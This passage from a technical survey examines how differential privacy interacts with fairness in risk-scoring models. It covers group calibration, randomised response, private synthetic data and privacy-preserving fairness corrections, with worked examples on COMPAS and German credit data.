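| Highest true risk the lender accepts after correction | 21% | 6% |

Group B gains a little, group A becomes miscalibrated, and the lender still holds group B to a much stricter standard.

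### What separate corrections require

A separate correction for each group would solve this, but the lender would need to know every applicant's group to fit the correction and to apply it. Regulation B rules this out for race and sex in US lending.

Fitting the corrections also uses privacy budget. If the groups do not overlap, fitting one correction per group at ε = 1 still gives ε = 1 overall under the add-or-remove definition, since each person affects only one correction. Under the replacement definition, the total can reach 2, because the new record may belong to a different group. If an agency corrects separately for race and for sex, each person affects two corrections, and the agency must divide the budget between them.

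The biggest obstacle is often the small number of records. If a tenth of the 800 German training records were set aside, they would include about 25 borrowers from the smaller group. To correct only these borrowers' average risk, an agency could add up the differences between outcomes and predictions and publish the total with Laplace noise. At ε = 1, the correction would have a margin of about ±21 percentage points. For the 78 women in a tenth of the COMPAS training records, the margin would be about ±10 points. Most of the uncertainty in both cases comes from the small number of people, so a larger ε would help little.

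Corrections with more parameters need even more data. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*, tested several corrections in federated learning, where records stay on separate devices or with separate organisations. The original models had no differential privacy, so only the correction added privacy noise. On photographs of house numbers at ε = 1, temperature scaling barely changed the error, from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent. Correcting each bin separately raised it to 6.9 per cent, and a small neural network to 10.0 per cent. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) uses private histograms of scores for yes-or-no predictions. This approach suits risk scores better, but small groups would still have few people in each bin.

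Multicalibration means calibrating predictions for many overlapping groups at once. With k yes-or-no characteristics, people fall into as many as 2ᵏ combinations. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that predicting the observed average in each combination takes a number of records roughly proportional to 2ᵏ/α², where α is the permitted calibration error. Halving that error therefore takes about four times as many records, even without privacy noise.

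*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not require anyone to specify the protected groups. This could help lenders that cannot record race, but it would not guarantee calibration by race if the available features did not identify the affected borrowers. Noise may also help. Multicalibration algorithms repeatedly search the same records for the worst-calibrated group, so they can correct accidental patterns, and differential privacy limits this. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) says that earlier work noted that this might reduce the number of records needed, but with loose bounds and little empirical testing.

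### The missing measurements by group

Demelius and colleagues, Naidu, and Suleymanov and colleagues report accuracy, ranking or error rates in their recent COMPAS experiments, but not calibration within groups. Bu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measure calibration without breaking it down by group. It is plausible that private training makes risk scores less calibrated for one race or sex, but none of these studies tests this.

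The nearest exception is *FSL-BDP* (2026), which trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, and compared predicted with actual repayment over 24 months in 27 states. The predicted curves stayed within the confidence bands in the states it describes, including Nevada and Arizona, where defaults were more common. But a state is not a protected group, and a model could be calibrated in every state while overstating risk for Black borrowers and understating it for white borrowers. The study also uses Bayesian differential privacy, a variant whose guarantee depends on how the data are distributed.

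Predictive parity is only a partial substitute for calibration, because it doesn't take into account the probabilities attached to positive predictions or anyone below the cutoff. In the lending example, halving the log-odds changes the predicted probabilities but not the predictive parity gap at a cutoff of 0.50.

A perfectly calibrated model can also have a gap in positive predictive value between groups. Suppose everyone it flags has a risk of either 60 or 90 per cent. If one group's flagged members are evenly split between the two, 75 per cent of that group's positive predictions prove correct. If four fifths of the other group's flagged members have the lower risk, only 66 per cent of its positive predictions prove correct. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) constructs calibrated scores for Black and white defendants from the COMPAS data and finds that, for white defendants,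 a cutoff alone cannot produce the best decisions that satisfy equal predictive values.

Researchers who kept their models' predicted probabilities could fill much of this gap without training new models. They would only need to calculate each group's calibration slope and intercept, with margins of error, for the ordinary and private models on the same test records.

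## Noise added to the records: randomised response and synthetic data

The tests described so far can only be run by someone who holds the true records. Under randomised response nobody holds them, and with private synthetic data only one organisation does. Noise in the records can change how a model treats people, and it can also change how fair the same model looks to an auditor.

### How randomised response hides a gap

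Suppose a court wants to test a model for racial bias without keeping a reliable record of anyone's race. Each defendant answers a yes-or-no question about race through a program that reports the true answer with probability

π = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, π is 0.73. A report of "yes" is then at most π/(1 − π) = e^ε times as likely to come from one group as from the other, which is the differential privacy guarantee applied to a single answer. The guarantee covers nothing else, so prior arrests and the person's presence in the file stay visible unless the program randomises them too.

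At ε = 1, if the two groups are the same size, 27 per cent of the people reported as members of each group belong to the other. This mixing multiplies any difference between the groups' rates by 2π − 1, or 0.46, so a gap of 10 points appears as 4.6 points. When the groups differ in size, a larger share of the people reported as members of the smaller group are misclassified. Women make up 18 per cent of the COMPAS defendants, so about 63 per cent of the reported women would be men.

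| ε | Chance of a true report | Share of the gap that remains, equal groups | Share that remains, one group 18% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The miscoded sex column in the German credit file shrinks measured gaps in the same way as randomised response, but an auditor knows the error rate of randomised response and can correct for it.

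### Correcting the counts

Let N_A and N_B be the true numbers of, say, false positives in two groups, and N′_A and N′_B the numbers in the reported groups. On average N′_A is πN_A + (1 − π)N_B, and the reverse holds for N′_B. Solving the two equations gives

N_A = [πN′_A − (1 − π)N′_B]/(2π − 1).

The next table applies randomised response at ε = 1 to the people with a new arrest among the 300 invented defendants.

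| | True group A | True group B | Reported group A | Reported group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 100 | 20 | 78.5 | 41.5 |
| Of these, predicted positive | 80 | 10 | 61.2 | 28.8 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The noise reduces the measured gap from 0.30 to 0.085. Applying the formula to the noisy counts of 61.2 and 28.8 recovers the true counts of 80 and 10, and the other row works the same way. The auditor has to correct the counts before calculating any rates. Dividing the measured gap by 0.46 would give 0.18 instead of 0.30, because that factor is right only for groups of equal size.

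The correction removes the bias but widens the margin of error. With equal groups at ε = 1, the margin becomes 2.2 times as wide, and the auditor needs 4.7 times as many people to bring it back to its original width. The margin on the accuracy gap between races in the COMPAS test set would grow from 0.04 to 0.09. For the usual division by "sex" in 200 German test records, it would grow from 0.13 to 0.30.

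Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, mention this kind of collection as an option for organisations that cannot hold data on race, but they set aside whether it would be legal.

### What happens when a model trains on the noisy column

Randomising a column that the model never uses does not change the model's decisions. For a US lender, race and sex would be such columns, since Regulation B bars both as inputs.

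When the protected attribute is an input to the model, the noise can change its decisions. In *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the true attribute and one on the randomised attribute, then tested both on true records to keep the hiding effect out of the results.

Their theory considers people whose other features are all identical. It assumes that the model gives everyone in a reported group the outcome most common in that group. Let Δ_A be the number of people in group A with the good outcome minus the number with the bad one. Randomised response replaces Δ_A with

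πΔ_A + (1 − π)Δ_B.

Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A have the good outcome and 30 of 100 in group B, so that Δ_A = 20 and Δ_B = −40. An ordinary model approves all of A and none of B. At ε = 1, group A's balance drops to 3.9 and the decisions stay the same. Once ε falls below 0.69, the balance turns negative and the model refuses everybody, which closes the gap only by making group A worse off. With 70 good outcomes in A and 40 in B, the same noise would have led the model to approve everybody, because the larger majority determines the decision for both groups.

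Among people with identical features, therefore, the gap can shrink or disappear but not reverse, though it can reverse over the whole population if other features are related to the group. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' artificial datasets, 88 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other share a certain value of the only other feature. The ordinary model approves people with that value only if they belong to the second group, which gives approval rates of about 6 and 46 per cent. Under the theory, a small enough ε makes the model approve everyone with that value, so the first group's rate rises to 94 per cent while the second group's stays at 46. In the experiment, the gap changed from 0.39 in favour of the second group to 0.46 in favour of the first.

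### The results on COMPAS and German credit

Makhlouf and colleagues also trained random forests on real data, averaging 100 runs at each ε from 0.5 to 16. On 5,915 COMPAS records, randomising race cut the demographic parity gap between Black defendants and everyone else from 0.21 to 0.15. The forests were trained to predict the vendor's COMPAS risk score rather than rearrest. The gap narrowed because they rated fewer of the other defendants low-risk, while the share of Black defendants rated low-risk did not change.

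The theory does not explain this result very well. The published frequencies split defendants into four groups by race and number of prior offences, and fewer than half of each group have the low-risk label. A model that predicted the majority label in each group would rate nobody low-risk, so its gap would be zero with or without noise. The measured gap must therefore depend on columns that the forest could use but the frequencies leave out. Only 24 per cent of all the defendants have the low-risk label, whereas about half of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file score from 1 to 4, so the study presumably used a stricter cutoff.

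On German credit, the gaps rose and fell as ε changed. Makhlouf and colleagues attribute this to the uniform discrimination assumption in their proof. It requires that a group that does better than the other at one value of the remaining features never does worse at any other value. They checked the assumption using credit history.

| Credit history, as labelled | "Men" who repaid | "Women" who repaid |
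|---|---|---|
| Critical account | 79% | 89% |
| Past credit duly repaid | 68% | 59% |

Borrowers labelled as women do better in the first row and worse in the second, so the data violate the assumption. But in all four cells, most borrowers repaid. Under the theory's own rule, the model would therefore approve everyone, whatever the noise, and the violation could not make its results unstable. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that credit history may be a poor choice of feature, but the small sample is at least as likely a cause. Borrowers with "critical" accounts also repaid more often than those with clean records, which suggests that the mislabelled sex column is not the only coding error.

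Under a further theorem, noise can only narrow the gap in true positive rates. The theorem assumes that the outcome does not depend on the group once the other features are known. The COMPAS frequencies are far from meeting this assumption. Among defendants with few priors, 19 per cent of the Black defendants and 44 per cent of the others have the low-risk label.

### When noise amounts to deleting the column

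Arcolezi and colleagues compared seven ways of randomising answers on census income data, Texas health insurance records and law students' exam results. They randomised four attributes at once and, as in the later study, tested on true records. Most gaps between groups narrowed slightly. On the income data, the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 0.37 to about 0.34 at ε = 0.25, while measures of predictive performance fell by roughly one per cent.

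The title's "NO" is too strong, though. On the Texas data, the accuracy gap between people with and without a disability grew from 0.17 to 0.30. The gap already favoured disabled people, whom the study treats as the disadvantaged group, but an agency that wanted equal accuracy would still have to count its growth as a harm.

Randomising four attributes means dividing ε among them. The paper proposes giving each attribute a share in proportion to its number of categories, and finds that this generally improves fairness. In the income data, sex has 2 of the 122 categories, so at ε = 1 its share is 0.016. Randomised response would then report the true sex 50.4 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. Even at ε = 50, it would do so only 69 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore be the same as from deleting the sex column, so a model trained without that column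 would have been a useful comparison.

### A mechanism designed to shrink the gap

Ordinary randomised response gives members of both groups the same probability of reporting their group truthfully. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, found the pair of probabilities that leaves the smallest difference in outcomes between the reported groups at a given ε. Members of the larger group report either group with probability one half, and members of the smaller group report truthfully with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. At ε = 1 this second probability is 0.82, and for groups of equal size 35 per cent of the original difference remains, compared with 46 per cent under ordinary randomised response.

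The mechanism minimises the gap that an auditor would see in the noisy data. On its own, this would only hide unfairness better, so the case for the mechanism depends on its effect on trained models. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that a smaller gap in the data leads to a smaller demographic parity gap in the model, but only for models that are equally accurate, cannot improve accuracy or fairness without worsening the other, and predict the good outcome as often as it occurs. In their experiments on the income and law student data, which used people's true groups for testing, the mechanism left smaller gaps than randomised response at similar accuracy. Its advantage grew with ε, because the larger group keeps answering at random however weak the privacy requirement becomes. At large ε, the gain comes from discarding information that the privacy requirement would have allowed the model to keep.

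The COMPAS and German credit experiments compare the mechanism with existing fairness corrections, not with randomised response. On COMPAS at ε = 1, the mechanism had a demographic parity gap of 0.243, compared with 0.268 for a method that adjusts the model after training. Both were 68.1 per cent accurate. On German credit, the mechanism was 76.3 per cent accurate, compared with 70.4 per cent for a method that reweights the training records. Both had a gap in true positive rates of 0.197.

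### Auditing a dataset through noisy answers

An auditor may not need individual records if the organisation holding them will give noisy answers to questions about them. In *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) tried this on ProPublica's table of 11,757 defendants, asking for the typical COMPAS score of each racial group.

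| Group | Average, no privacy | Average, ε = 1 | Median, no privacy | Median, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.21 | 5.19 | 2.83 | 8.21 |
| White | 3.88 | 3.84 | 1.25 | 29.93 |
| Hispanic | 3.75 | 3.48 | 1.63 | −7.64 |
| Asian | 3.06 | 2.97 | 2.20 | −3.58 |
| Native American | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.32 | 9.22 |
| Other | 2.94 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 14.01 |

The averages remain usable after noise is added, but the medians do not. On a scale from 1 to 10, one person can change the average of a group of n people by at most 9/n, so large groups need little noise. Vologdin and colleagues assume that one person could change the median by 10 points, whatever the size of the group. At ε = 1, the noise added to the median then has a standard deviation of 14, which is wider than the whole scale.

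The table's column without privacy cannot contain true medians, because it includes a value of 0.75 and the scores start at 1. The Hispanic average is about 0.28 lower at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, although the noise should be ten times smaller at ε = 10.

The organisation could do better, and avoid the impossible medians, by publishing how many members of a group have each of the ten scores, with Laplace noise added to each count. As with a published confusion table, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4 at ε = 1, or 2.8 if the guarantee covers replacing a record. Anyone can calculate the median from the counts, and with thousands of people in a group it will almost always be right.

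Vologdin and colleagues also propose three single-number measures of unfairness in a dataset. One takes the distance between the observed combinations of two attributes, such as race and outcome, and those expected if the two were unrelated, then squares it and doubles the result. The Laplace noise needed has an average size of 16/(nε). For race and recorded rearrest among the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the two-year file, the measure is about 0.007, and the noise at ε = 1 averages 0.003. Four noisy counts would give the difference in base rates, 0.12, to within a few thousandths. Publishing the counts is therefore far more precise for a simple comparison of two groups, and it also shows which group has the higher rate.

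### Auditing a decision tree

The same approach works for a finished model. In *Privacy Constrained Fairness Estimation for Decision Trees*, van der Steen, Vink and Kaya (2023) consider a developer who lacks data on race and sex and a trusted third party who has it. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort people into end points, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction. The developer asks the third party how many members of each group fall into each leaf with a favourable prediction, and how large the groups are overall. Half of the privacy budget goes to the group sizes and half to the leaf counts. Each leaf count can use the whole of that second half because nobody is in two leaves.

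The answers need noise even though they are only counts. A dishonest developer could submit two models that treat only one person differently, then work out that person's group from the difference between the exact answers.

Van der Steen and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, German credit and other data, and report low errors with Laplace noise, especially for simple trees. A simpler tree has fewer leaves, so fewer noisy counts contribute to the error. At ε = 0.5, the noise in each leaf count has a standard deviation of 5.7. In their German test set of 333 borrowers, the smaller "sex" group has about 103 people, so one favourable leaf adds an error of 5.5 percentage points to that group's approval rate, and four together add 11 points. For women in the COMPAS test set of 2,057 people, the errors are about 1.5 and 3 points.

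This audit estimates demographic parity and nothing else, since it asks for no outcomes. A model that had stopped flagging anybody would pass it.

### How synthetic records are made

The most successful methods for tables of personal data build artificial records from marginals, which are tables of counts for a few columns at a time, such as race by rearrest. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) describes two of these methods, the Adaptive Iterative Mechanism (AIM) and the Maximum Spanning Tree method (MST), both of which work in three stages.

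1. Select the marginals to use. MST privately estimates how strongly each pair of columns is related, then keeps the strongest links that connect all the columns without forming a loop. AIM picks informative marginals over several rounds.
2. Measure the chosen marginals by adding noise to their counts.
3. Generate records by fitting a joint distribution to the noisy counts and sampling from it.

The selection stage can change the gaps between groups even without noise, because the synthetic data may not preserve a relationship that none of the selected marginals contains. For example, if the method keeps the links between race and prior arrests and between prior arrests and rearrest, but not the one between race and rearrest, the gap in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants may differ in the synthetic data.

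| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with many priors | 60% | 40% |
| Rearrested, many priors | 65% | 55% |
| Rearrested, few priors | 40% | 30% |
| True base rate | 55% | 40% |
| Base rate in the synthetic data | 50% | 45% |

In the synthetic data, 61 per cent of people with many priors and 34 per cent of those with few are rearrested, whatever their race. The difference in base rates between the two racial groups falls from 15 percentage points to about 5. A model trained on these records may treat the two groups more alike, but an auditor with only these records could not tell whether that was justified.

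### What happens to small groups

Noise in the measuring stage matters most for small counts. If a method splits ε = 1 evenly over ten marginals and uses Laplace noise, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 14. A count of 2,000 hardly changes, but a count of 20 can come out anywhere from −10 to 50, so the group may vanish from the synthetic data or more than double in size.

Whether small groups tend to grow or shrink depends on how a method handles negative counts. If it simply sets them to zero, a combination of characteristics that nobody has would gain five invented people on average, and a marginal with 100 such combinations would gain about 500. The COMPAS file that Angelozzi and Arcolezi use has 5,050 rows, of which about 3,030 go into the synthesizer, so scaling the total back down would noticeably shrink the large groups.

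Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) found in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* that some methods of generating synthetic data enlarge small groups and shrink large ones (the Robin Hood effect), while others make small groups even smaller (the Matthew effect). According to Angelozzi and Arcolezi's summary, classifiers trained on the synthetic data performed worse for minority groups. Adding artificial records to a group evidently does not help it much if their features and outcomes are mostly noise.

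The type of synthesizer also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2022) compared four and found that most made classifiers less fair, but that MST did better than methods based on generative adversarial networks. In these networks, one neural network produces records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Pereira and colleagues (2023) found that methods based on marginals tended to preserve accuracy within groups and often maintained or improved group fairness measures. Some of that improvement could come from the synthetic data losing relationships between group and outcome, as in the example above.

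Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested the synthetic-data generators AIM and MST on COMPAS, two income datasets and one artificial dataset, with ε from 0.05 to 20 and 20 random seeds. They trained classifiers on synthetic records and tested them on real ones, which is the appropriate design. Synthetic data alone could worsen both accuracy and fairness, and they mainly studied whether standard fairness corrections could reverse this. They used no loan data, and they reduced race to two categories before generating any records, so their results cannot show what happens to the smallest racial groups in COMPAS.

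An analyst who has only synthetic records can easily overstate the precision of a result, because a synthesizer can generate any number of rows. With 100,000 synthetic borrowers based on the German credit file, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the difference in default rates between the two "sex" groups. But the file contains only 1,000 real borrowers, so the actual margin is at least 6 points, even before accounting for the privacy noise.

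## Correcting unfairness in a private model and what it costs in privacy

Most methods for narrowing a gap between groups require each person's group membership and often their outcome. Differential privacy is supposed to protect this information, so a correction either uses some of the privacy budget or leaves some records unprotected. A correction can also make the model fit some people's records more closely, which makes those people easier to detect in the training data.

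### Why no private algorithm can guarantee fairness with certainty

In *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (2019), Rachel Cummings and three colleagues argued that a differentially private algorithm with δ = 0 cannot guarantee equal true positive rates across groups and still beat a constant prediction. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a mistake in their proof, which relies on a population where two groups are said to have different true positive rates when both rates are 1. Agarwal proved a stronger result that also covers demographic parity and equalized odds, and that holds even if the algorithm may leave a small gap between groups.

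The proof starts from the definition of differential privacy, under which replacing one record divides the probability of producing a given classifier by at most e^ε. A classifier that was possible before the replacement is therefore still possible after it. Replacing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so every classifier that is possible on one is possible on all of them. Output perturbation is an example, because its noise can have any direction and length and so can produce any set of weights from any records.

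An algorithm that guarantees fairness can then produce only classifiers that are fair on every possible dataset. The rule "flag anyone with four or more prior arrests" might be fair in one county. In another, every Black defendant might have at least four prior arrests and every white defendant none. The rule would flag every Black defendant and no white defendants, so the demographic parity gap would be 1. The equalized odds gap would also be 1 if each group included people with and without a new arrest. Agarwal constructs such a population for any rule that treats two people differently, so the algorithm can produce only classifiers that make the same prediction for everyone. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes the algorithm has full knowledge of the population.

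The theorem rules out only a guarantee that the algorithm always produces a fair classifier. With the 4,320 COMPAS training records and ε = 1, the argument shows that the probability of producing an unfair classifier is at least e^(−4,320) times its probability on some other dataset, a factor with more than 1,800 zeros after the decimal point. An algorithm could still be fair with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, and Agarwal leaves such guarantees open.

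Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, cite the impossibility theorem as their reason for allowing δ above zero. A positive δ does break the proof, because an output can then be possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour. But their method does not need a positive δ. It guarantees a small gap only with high probability, so the theorem does not rule it out even when δ = 0. Their correction adds only Laplace noise, which has δ = 0. If they applied it to a model trained with Chaudhuri and colleagues' output perturbation, which also has δ = 0, the whole procedure would satisfy the strict definition.

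### Equalized odds from noisy counts

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, consider a company that holds customer records without race and a regulator that knows the customers' race. Cryptography would let them train a model together without showing each other their data, but it does not limit what the finished model reveals. A support vector machine, for example, stores some of its training records. If race is one of the features, anyone with the model can read the race of the people in those records.

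Their simpler method therefore applies differential privacy to the protected attribute, in four steps.

1. Train a classifier without the protected attribute.
2. Count the people with each combination of group, outcome and prediction. For two groups, these are the eight counts in a confusion table.
3. Add Laplace noise with an average size of 2/ε to each count. The 2 is there because changing one person's group lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1.
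4. From the noisy counts, calculate how often to change each group's positive and negative predictions at random, so that the equalized odds gap stays within a chosen limit at the lowest cost in accuracy.

For the 300 invented defendants, with exact counts and a limit of zero, the method leaves group B's predictions unchanged and cancels 37.5 per cent of the positive predictions in group A.

| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before and after |
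|---|---|---|---|
| People predicted positive | 120 | 75 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.70 |

The equalized odds gap falls from 0.30 to zero, but nobody in group B gets a better prediction. A court that followed the model would release 45 more people from group A, chosen at random, and 30 of them would be rearrested. The accuracy gap rises from zero to 0.075.

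The privacy noise adds little error to the correction unless some group has very few people with a given outcome. Group B has only 20 people with a new arrest, so at ε = 1 the noise shifts its estimated true positive rate by about 10 percentage points in a typical run. The shift is 0.2 points for the 966 white defendants with a new arrest in ProPublica's two-year file. It is about 3 points for the roughly 75 bad loans in the smaller "sex" group of the German training data, which is less than the sampling error.

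The method also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which rules it out for race and sex in US lending. Even without noise, it may not find the most accurate fair classifier. Its privacy guarantee covers only the protected attribute, so an attacker could still learn about someone's prior arrests or missed payments. Protecting the whole record would require private training in the first step, which would use part of the privacy budget.

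### Fairness constraints during private training

Jagielski and colleagues' other method builds fairness into training and does not need the protected attribute to make decisions. It adapts exponentiated gradient reduction, an existing non-private method, and repeats the following steps.

1. Set a penalty for each difference between the groups' error rates, with a cap of B on the total.
2. Choose a classifier with a low sum of error and penalties. Make this choice partly at random, so that it satisfies differential privacy.
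3. Measure the differences that remain, add Laplace noise to them, and raise the penalties on the largest.

The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

Without privacy, an analyst can add rounds until the classifier is as close as desired to the best fair one, but with privacy each round uses some of the privacy budget, so more rounds mean more noise in each. The cap B involves a similar trade-off. A higher cap allows stricter fairness because the bound on unfairness contains the term 1/B, but the bound on accuracy loss grows in proportion to B.

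Jagielski and colleagues show that the trade-off becomes milder if the model is allowed to use the protected attribute in its decisions, though they prove this only for equal false positive rates. An institution that may not use race in decisions therefore loses more accuracy for the same privacy and fairness. US lenders may be unable to use the method at all, because US law, as the paper describes it, prevents the use of race in developing credit models as well as in applying them.

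### Demographic parity with separate cutoffs

Demographic parity is easier to correct privately because it does not depend on outcomes. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh estimate the share of each group that a private model flags, add noise to both shares, and then randomly change predictions to bring both shares to their midpoint.

In the invented table, the model flags 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. To bring both to 45 per cent, the method cancels a quarter of the positive predictions in group A and flags, at random, about 21 per cent of the people in group B whom the model had cleared. With ε = 1 for each group's share, the noise typically leaves a gap of about one percentage point between the groups. But of the 15 people newly flagged in group B, 13 would not have been rearrested. Accuracy falls from 0.70 in both groups to 0.65 in group A and 0.59 in group B.

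Say, Denis and Pinot (2025), in *Fairness Meets Privacy*, move the cutoff instead, so only people near it get a different prediction. They first train a private model on records with known outcomes. On a separate set of records without outcomes, they estimate the size of each group and find the best adjustment with noisy gradient steps. For a yes-or-no prediction, their rule flags a person in one group if the predicted probability exceeds

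1/2 + c/(2π₁)

and a person in the other group if it exceeds

1/2 − c/(2π₂),

where π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of the population and c is the adjustment. If the groups make up two thirds and one third of the population and c is 0.04, the cutoffs are 0.53 and 0.44. The smaller group's cutoff moves twice as far because changing the flagged share of a small group affects fewer people.

Using separate records for the two steps keeps their ε values from adding up to a larger total. An agency could also use records of people whose two-year follow-up is not over, and a lender could use records of rejected applicants, since these records do not need known outcomes.

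Say and colleagues prove that the expected demographic parity gap exceeds its target by at most a constant times log(N)/√N, where N is the number of records without outcomes. This bound is nearly as good as those of the best non-private methods. If the constant were 1, the excess could be up to 0.09 with a fifth of the Adult data, 0.20 with a fifth of the COMPAS file and 0.37 with a fifth of the German file. On benchmarks this small, researchers still have to measure the gap directly.

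They compared their method with earlier ones by Tran and colleagues (2021) and by Lowy, Gupta and Razaviyayn (2023) on the Adult data, at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. Their method made fewer errors at similar or smaller demographic parity gaps, and they report similar results on the Taiwan card default data. However, their method may have had an advantage because it uses each person's group for every decision, whereas the 2023 method acts during training. Jagielski and colleagues' results suggest that access to the group helps. The same ε may also stand for different guarantees, since Say and colleagues write that the 2023 method protects only the protected attribute, while Ghoukasian and Asoodeh list it as protecting every feature.

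### Eight corrections tested on synthetic data

A developer who trains on private synthetic records can apply any standard fairness correction to them without using more of the privacy budget. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether these corrections still work on synthetic records. On COMPAS and their three other datasets, they combined eight corrections with three types of model (boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression), at twelve values of ε and with 20 random seeds.

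| Correction | Stage | What it changes | Result on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Before training | The weight of each record | Smaller demographic parity gaps, some loss of accuracy |
| Disparate impact remover | Before training | The features, to make the groups' distributions similar | Little effect |
| Learning fair representations | Before training | The features, to hide the group | Gaps often near zero, largest loss of accuracy |
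| Exponentiated gradient reduction | During training | Penalties on unfairness, adjusted in rounds | Moderate improvement, little loss of accuracy |
| Grid search reduction | During training | Penalties on unfairness, from a fixed list | Little effect |
| Reject option classification | After training | Predictions near the cutoff | Large improvement, moderate loss of accuracy |
| Equalized odds post-processing | After training | Predictions, at random within groups | Large improvement, moderate loss of accuracy |
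| Calibrated equalized odds | After training | Predictions, while trying to keep calibration | Inconsistent |

Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing gave the most consistent trade-offs across datasets, models and privacy budgets. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that these methods do well because they adjust finished predictions and do not have to learn a correction from distorted records. On COMPAS, learning fair representations failed for some seeds and values of ε because the training data it produced contained only one of the two outcomes, so no classifier could be trained.

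The two most reliable corrections require each person's group for every decision. A lender that cannot use race when making decisions would have to choose reweighing or exponentiated gradient reduction instead, which require it only during training.

The improvement also depends on the measure. The next table compares private models with and without a correction, averaged over all eight corrections.

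| Gap between groups | Average change | Comparisons in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.020 | 40% |
| True positive rate | −0.119 | 73% |
| Demographic parity | −0.088 | 74% |

On average, the corrections widened the accuracy gap, as equalized odds post-processing did for the invented defendants. The paper gives very narrow confidence intervals for these averages, based on 20,998 comparisons, but the comparisons come from only four datasets. About 9 per cent of the full set of 23,040 comparisons are missing, perhaps partly because of failed runs.

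To rank the three stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured each model's distance from perfect accuracy and a gap of zero. Post-processing came closer than corrections before training in 73 per cent of comparisons, and closer than corrections during training in 79 per cent. A useless model can still do well on this measure. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75 per cent of the time with no gap, which gives a distance of 0.18, the same as a model with an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.20. They also calculated the distance with the F1-score, which would penalise the constant prediction heavily, so the ranking does not depend on accuracy alone.

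The choice of synthesizer limits what any correction can achieve. With AIM, several corrections brought the private models close to corrected models trained on real data. With MST, predictive performance stayed well below that level even at large ε, probably because raising ε cannot restore the relationships between columns that MST leaves out.

### Calibrating on unprotected records

In the main experiments, the synthesizer was trained on 60 per cent of the real records. The post-processing methods then used another 20 per cent, without any noise, to decide which predictions to change. On COMPAS, the privacy guarantee therefore does not cover about 1,010 people. Angelozzi and Arcolezi acknowledge this and ran a second version in which the post-processing methods also used synthetic records.

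Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing still gave the best trade-offs, although the synthetic calibration records had a more noticeable effect when ε was below 1. In this version, the synthesizer used 80 per cent of the real records, a third more than before, which may have offset some of the harm.

Another solution for equalized odds post-processing is to use the noisy counts of Jagielski and colleagues. About 160 of the 1,010 COMPAS calibration records belong to white defendants with a new arrest. Adding enough Laplace noise to protect whole records at ε = 1 would typically change this group's estimated true positive rate by less than one percentage point, so there is little reason to leave the calibration records unprotected in a file of this size.

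### Corrections combined with private training

Suleymanov and colleagues applied fairness corrections to models trained with differential privacy directly on real records. The next table shows how private training at ε = 8 changed neural networks' accuracy on COMPAS, compared with ordinary training under the same correction.

| Correction | No new arrest, white | No new arrest, others | New arrest, white | New arrest, others |
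|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −2.9 | −26.3 | −7.6 |
| Reweighing | −7.0 | −3.1 | +6.9 | +3.3 |
| Disparate impact remover | −1.9 | −0.4 | +6.8 | −0.4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | +20.9 | +22.6 | −72.9 | −38.2 |

Reweighing and the disparate impact remover each stopped private training from making the network miss far more white defendants who had a new arrest. With exponentiated gradient, the private network did much worse, identifying fewer than 5 per cent of the people with a new arrest in either group. Reweighing does not fix the problem in every model, since private random forests with reweighing still missed many more people with a new arrest than ordinary forests did.

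When a correction uses real records, that use must count towards ε. Reweighing needs the number of people in each group with each outcome, and exponentiated gradient measures the gaps in every round. If an analyst adds noise only to the gradients and leaves these figures exact, the stated ε does not cover the whole procedure.

### How a fairness constraint can expose the people it helps

Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri found in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness constraints can make the disadvantaged group's records easier to detect through membership inference. This happens because a model can meet a constraint on the training data by memorising some of that data.

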